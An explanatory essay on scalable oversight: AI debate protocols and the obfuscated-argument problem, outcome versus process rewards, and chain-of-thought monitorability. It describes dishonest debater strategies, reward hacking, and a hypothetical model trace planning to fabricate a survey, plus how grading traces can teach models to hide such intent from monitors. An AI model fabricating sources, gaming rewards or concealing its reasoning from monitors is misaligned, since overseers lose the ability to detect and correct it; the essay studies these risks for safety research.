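Testing steps by challenge can be very efficient. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. One says what the state was halfway through, and the other says which half contains the mistake. If they keep halving the disputed part, they reach a single step after about 20 rounds, and the judge can check it. Luo and colleagues also find errors by halving, but in a debate the critic chooses which half to search, so nobody needs an answer key.

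*AI safety via debate* proves that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Some of these problems would probably take the judge far too long to solve directly. The paper's only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about a digit by revealing pixels to a judge that saw only six of them, and this raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

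The judge in such a debate needs to check only one step, much as a marker can check one line of algebra. The judge accepts the other steps because an opponent who wanted to win did not challenge them. The lack of a challenge is good evidence that those steps are correct only if the opponent could have found a mistake in them.

Some disputes also don't narrow to a fact the judge can look up. A debate about whether free buses reduce traffic might lead to a survey table showing how the new passengers used to travel. But two debaters could argue for many rounds about whether poverty matters more than congestion without reaching such a fact.

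### What the debaters have to defend

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Their *Debate update* (2020) describes several ways a dishonest debater could win and the rules they introduced in response.

Some claims are hard to call true or false. A standard example is "The King of France is bald", because France has no king. So debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better, rather than whether a claim is true.

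A debater could also make claims that were each correct but misleading together, and attacking any one of them would achieve nothing. The new rules therefore let the opponent dispute whether the claims together support the debater's answer. For the bus passage, someone could then accept (4) and (5) and still argue that the reply doesn't answer the objection.

Debaters also made vague statements and later gave them whatever meaning was convenient. To prevent this when the debaters are models, one can save a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent can then ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute.

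Claims about probability needed a separate scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to what happened wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then scores higher on average, at about −0.10 compared with −0.18.

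### Arguments in which nobody can find the faulty step

None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say which step is faulty.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know to be composite, meaning that smaller numbers multiply to make it. Nobody has published its factors. The honest debater can show that it is composite with a reliable test that doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues:

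1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she always knew which to challenge, she could factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that her proof must also contain a mistake, though he can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist. They were more worried about the physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true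 and that it supports his answer, then repeats this with another claim. After many rounds, he has probably relied on several false claims, and neither debater knows which ones are false.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one is false. A judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99 times out of 100. An honest argument of the same length would pass every time, so the judge can hardly tell the two apart from one check. One honest argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was roughly between 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

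This is a serious problem for the dialectical definition. Each step of the dishonest argument may survive every specific objection anyone can make, even though the argument is wrong. The honest debater can rightly object that at least one step must be false, but that isn't an objection to any particular step.

### Putting a probability on every step

The proof in the original debate proposal assumes that an honest debater has enormous computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed how an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computation. But their method requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

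The later paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets the debaters explore only part of the argument but gives them different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They then break that subclaim down in the same way, and a human judges the last one. In the final round, Alice's reward is

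$$a\,(z - p),$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $z$ is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob gets the opposite reward. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's new estimates agree with his previous ones.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 0.9 chance of being true but that they aren't all true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0. Bob therefore only has to give reasonable odds and no longer has to find the false step.

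Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates. He has wrongly rejected Alice's conclusion, but each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, so she gains very little by correcting him. To limit this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a stable argument. Suppose we change the true answer to each subclaim with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, in any combination we like. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

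$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The smaller $\rho$ is, the less the conclusion depends on small errors. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10, because picking one at random and making it false changes each subclaim with probability 0.1 and always changes the conclusion. Now suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Two of the eight must be wrong before the conclusion fails. Picking two at random and making them false changes each of the eight with probability 0.25, so $\rho$ is 4.

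This makes a large difference to training. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and people could check an argument for that answer by judging its smallest parts.
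- The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim she uses.
- She can find at least one sufficiently stable way to break the question down.
- The estimator can use more computation than the prover. The amount grows very quickly with the number of subclaims offered at once, so there can be only a few.

If there is no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct answer from the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantee is a theorem, not an experimental result, and it concerns average rewards, so it doesn't ensure that the judge gets every question right. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

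Steps in mathematical proofs are usually easy to judge, but proofs may be hard for prover-estimator debate because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use Lean, the proof assistant, for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. An essay with many independent reasons might therefore suit prover-estimator debate better than a long proof. The bus passage wouldn't, since the case for (6) depends heavily on (1) and on the reply in (5). The passage also fails the first assumption if people with different values would judge the last subclaim differently.

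### What experiments on debate have measured

Most experiments test whether a debate helps a judge choose the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with models as debaters, and compared debate with giving the judge no help.

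These judges lacked information that the debaters had. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares each judge's belief after the debate with their belief before it, which helps separate the debate's effect from what the judge already knew.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | people | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
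| Khan and colleagues | people | 60% without help | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | a model | 48% without help | 76% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | people | 41.3% before the debate | 57.6% |

The gain in the last row is encouraging but uncertain. Its p-value is .028, and the percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. Even after the debate, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. The paper provides no real evidence for its claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value is 1.0. As the title indicates, weaker models acting as judges did not correct themselves as people did.

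These figures are for final verdicts rather than individual steps, so they don't show whether good arguments persuaded the judges. The two experiments on stories did check one kind of step automatically, by marking whether a debater's quotation appeared in the text. This check would expose an invented quotation, but it doesn't show that a real one supports the debater's conclusion.

Using debate in training doesn't necessarily produce labels for steps either. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer, and a critic's verdict or argument, and then labels the answer. This is still outcome supervision.

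*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. When the gap in ability was the same, oversight succeeded most often in the debate game. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. These results are also about who won each game.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) comes closer to testing inferences. In its design, a model writes each speech from two plans. The first fixes the evidence, the opposing claim and the conclusion, and the second controls how the speech connects the evidence to the conclusion. If changing only the second plan changes the judge's verdict, the judge is responding to how the speaker presents the reasoning and not to the facts. The same method could be used on the bus passage,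 but nobody could score the verdicts on (6) for accuracy without first deciding whether the city should abolish fares.

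## Do open-ended tasks need judgements of steps at all?

A developer who wants a model to write better essays on bus fares could ignore the steps in them. The model would write several essays on the same question, a judge would score each one as a whole, and training would make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody would have to decide whether sentence (5) is a step, or whether it answers the objection in (4).

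### From maths answers to writing

Rewarding only the result works very well when a program can check it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues trained an early version of their model, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. Human-written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that help a model, so rewarding steps that look like a person's might discourage both.

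R1-Zero was much weaker at writing. The final model, R1, went through several more stages of training, and Guo and colleagues tested it after each one. The last two columns of the table show a language model's judgements of responses to open-ended requests.

| Model | Competition maths | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained on checkable answers alone | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
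| R1 after imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After imitating more examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After a last stage that also rewarded preferred responses | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks added 15 points in maths but little on AlpacaEval, and the ArenaHard score fell. So practice on problems with checkable answers helped little with open-ended requests. The large gains on those requests came from imitating the first few thousand examples and from the last stage, when a trained reward model scored the responses.

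To build that reward model, Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses, and they kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They varied the order of the two responses in case DeepSeek-V3 favoured one position, and kept the winners and losers similar in length overall. They used ArenaHard's prompt format for these comparisons, so the reward model may have learned to reward much the same things as ArenaHard does. The gains in the last stage show that R1 got better at producing responses that this kind of judge prefers, which may or may not mean that it argued better.

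They also used the preference reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in that stage, because they found that longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates essays that open with a statistic. At first few essays do, so the error hardly matters. But training makes such essays more common, and eventually every essay may open with a statistic, relevant or not. Longer training gives the model more chances to exploit errors like this. A program that checks whether a number equals 14 has no such bias to exploit.

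Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on them remains an open problem.

*LongWriter-Zero* used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write very long texts, without giving it any examples to imitate. Separate reward models scored length, writing quality and format. The trained model beat models that had learned from examples, and it scored higher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on two writing tests. So a model can learn to write better, as judges measure it, without anyone labelling steps. But someone still had to decide what counts as good writing, and those decisions are built into the reward model for quality.

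### Right answers and right reasoning in the early comparisons

The case for judging steps began with two studies of mathematics that measured different things. Uesato and colleagues measured how often a model gave the wrong final answer to a grade-school problem and, separately, how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

Training on outcomes alone got about as many final answers right as training on human-written reasoning, with much less labelling. The best result cut the final-answer error rate from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%. But training on outcomes alone seems to have produced many more faulty steps, as the earlier figures of 3.4% and 12.4% suggest. Getting the reasoning right required either step-by-step supervision or a reward model that behaved as if it had been trained that way.

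An outcome reward model can learn to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed better with human labels of steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. This is probably because a wrong step in grade-school arithmetic nearly always makes the answer wrong, so the easiest way to predict a wrong answer is to detect a wrong step. We can't count on this in essays, because a bad inference often leaves the conclusion and the grade unchanged.

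Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. They had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and chose one solution to each in three ways:

| How they chose | Right final answer |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. Human labellers had mostly seen solutions that looked convincing but had the wrong answer. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they kept the training solutions the same and used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. The first set of labels marked each step, the second gave each whole solution a single mark based on the large model's assessment of its reasoning, and the third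 recorded only whether the final answer was right.

Step labels did best, but the single mark based on reasoning also beat checking the final answer, because it didn't reward bad solutions that happened to reach the right answer. So graders can get some of the benefit of looking at the reasoning without identifying which step is wrong. This is encouraging for essays, because an examiner can read an argument closely and still give it one mark.

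These percentages measure final answers, unlike Uesato and colleagues' counts of faulty steps. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so their study does not show what happens when a model trains on step scores.

### What later work changed

The advantage of step scores is less clear with later models. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on maths answers also got better at judging steps, without being rewarded for it. Existing process reward models did worse than a simple majority vote at choosing among solutions by strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The survey by Zheng and colleagues groups this work with other methods that get step scores without step labels.

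Feng and colleagues then let models rank their own solutions. This improved accuracy, but on difficult problems fewer than one in ten of the solutions a model approved were correct. A model that solves problems well may still be poor at judging solutions to the ones it can't solve. Majority voting doesn't help with essays either, because counting how many essays favour abolishing fares wouldn't tell us which essay to keep.

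Training on outcomes has a weakness of its own, which Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, try to repair. Many developers, including DeepSeek, have a model attempt each problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ gets reward $r_i$, it counts in training by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four attempts is right, it gets about 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training makes the right one more likely. If all four are wrong, they all get 0, and the reward doesn't change the model. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts 44% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that one small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in a standard set and 82.9% in a harder one.

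Step scores could fill this gap, because one failed attempt may contain better steps than another. But when Agrawal and colleagues combined the step scores into a single reward and trained on that reward alone, the scores rose while the number of right answers stayed the same. The process reward model was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

Their solution is to use step scores only when every attempt has failed. Each step's total is then its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and training compares that total with the average total across the attempts. They report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

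Comparing totals also blocks a simple form of reward hacking, because a trick that adds the same amount to every total, or multiplies every total by the same positive number, doesn't change the comparison. Other tricks can still work. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.8. The first step of the short attempt has a total of 2.4, which is the average over all nine steps, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The first step of the long attempt has a total of 4.8, so training reinforces it. Training could therefore favour splitting reasoning into more steps.

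Equal rewards are less of a problem for essays, because a judge scoring from 1 to 10 will rarely give every draft the same mark. But essays have no answer key to take priority over the step scores, so a developer who copied this method would be switching between two trained judges, either of which might be wrong.

### Do step scores help outside mathematics?

Two projects have tested this directly. One, *VersaPRM*, trained a process reward model on questions from many subjects, with a language model supplying most of the labels. Using the model's scores to weight a vote among answers to law questions raised accuracy by 7.9 points over an unweighted vote. A process reward model trained only on mathematics raised it by 1.3 points. So a model can learn something useful about steps in legal reasoning, but it needs examples from outside mathematics to do so.

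That comparison leaves out a good judge of whole responses. Lee and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that used mutual information, include one in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, which compares four kinds of reward model in 14 subjects. Two judged steps and two judged whole responses. In each pair, one model scored directly and the other wrote a critique first.

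Judging steps was no better than judging the whole response for the models that scored directly, and worse for the models that wrote critiques. The most reliable of the four models criticised the whole response and then gave one verdict.

Lee and colleagues blame noisy labels and long responses. If a checker has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, it will approve every step in 82% of sound 10-step responses but only 36% of sound 50-step responses. Responses in which the model fixes an early mistake cause further trouble.

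Giving each step a separate label and then combining the labels did badly. I don't think this is a reason to ignore reasoning, since the most successful judge wrote a critique of the reasoning before giving its verdict.

Both projects used multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU-Pro, so none of the 14 subjects is open-ended in the way that the essay on bus fares is. Even in subjects that seem close to essay writing, such as law, history, philosophy, psychology and economics, each question has up to ten options and an answer key that gives the right one.

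*RubricEM*, described earlier, is probably the closest thing to a direct test on open-ended work. Adding scores for planning, searching and reviewing produced better research reports than scoring the report alone. But its steps were whole stages of work and a language model judged the results, so it provides little evidence about whether labelling the inferences in an argument would help.

### What is left to decide without steps

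Developers of maths models who drop step labels can rely on the final answer, which is more certain than the labels because everyone agrees that the numerator is 14. Without step labels, developers of essay models rely on a judgement of the whole essay, which people also dispute.

Suppose an examiner gives the bus essay 6 out of 10 and the writer asks why. The examiner will probably say that (5) doesn't answer (4), that nothing supports (1), and that the essay never mentions the cost. These are judgements of steps, or of missing steps. If she gives only a total, she doesn't have to say where each step begins or how much each fault matters. But she still needs some idea of what makes a reply good enough, and another examiner who cares more about congestion than poverty may give the essay a different mark.

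Developers have a good practical reason to ask readers only for an overall score. Readers who share a scoring scheme can agree closely about the quality of school essays, even when they agree less about which sentence supports which. A developer may prefer one fairly consistent score to a dozen uncertain labels. The evidence doesn't show that developers also need step labels to produce essays these readers prefer.

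The council deciding about fares has a different problem. Suppose two essays both score 8, but one relies on an invented survey. If such inventions are rare, they will barely affect the model's average score, so the developer may not notice them. But the council needs to know that the survey in its essay is invented, and it can't learn this from the score. Reppert and colleagues, whose case for supervising the process came up earlier, were mainly concerned with people in the council's position.

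Both sides of this debate can therefore be right. Readers may still need to check steps even if step scores fail to improve accuracy, but that need doesn't by itself mean developers should turn the checks into rewards. Similarly, a newspaper can check the facts in every article without paying its reporters by the number of correct sentences.

### Rewarding the essay or rewarding the trace

Some developers now have a reason not to reward certain steps, even if they could judge them perfectly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

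The purpose of leaving the reasoning trace ungraded is to keep it useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes this in its trace. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for the trace) warns that if the reward depends on the trace, models may learn to write misleading ones.

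The bus essay shows how this could happen. Suppose the model writes in its trace, "I have no survey of the new passengers, but the examiner likes figures, so I'll make one up," and then cites the survey in the essay. If a grader penalises the essay for the invented source, the model has a reason to leave the survey out, though it may also learn to invent sources that are harder to catch. Either way, the trace may still show what it did. If a grader instead penalises the sentence in the trace, the model's easiest change is to drop that sentence and still cite the survey. The trace would then look better, but the essay would be just as bad and the fault harder to find.

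The risks of rewarding steps depend on whether the steps are in the essay or in the model's reasoning trace. A reader needs the essay's steps to be good, so rewarding them is at least an attempt to get what the reader wants. Nobody needs the trace to be well argued for its own sake, and it is useful partly because it can contain bad ideas, including ones the model tries and drops.

Developers can expose traces to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that this happened during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review, which draws on discussions with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees with the company's own analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. That is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show that deliberate and sustained grading would be harmless.

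The guideline conflicts less than it appears to with much of the research on step rewards, where a process reward model is usually an automated grader that reads the trace. It also seems to reverse the position of Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who argued that process supervision would make models safer by encouraging reasoning that people endorse. But their model's steps were the solution the user would read, and they used the scores to choose among solutions instead of training the model to write them. Using a process reward model in that way puts no pressure on the model to disguise anything.

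At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues scored only the final summary that the user sees for helpfulness, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For harmlessness, they scored the whole response, including the trace. They also rewarded traces for staying in one language, which made them easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The language reward probably makes the traces easier to monitor. The harmlessness reward is more worrying, because it rewards the model for keeping harmful plans out of the trace whether or not it has dropped them.

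A developer of essay models could reward good steps in the essay and have a separate monitor read the trace, without passing the monitor's findings to the training algorithm. Training could still affect the trace indirectly, because the same model writes both texts and habits it learns from writing the essay could carry over. And if the developer responds to every problem the monitor finds by changing the training and trying again until it finds none, the process will favour models whose traces look clean, even though no grader scored a trace.
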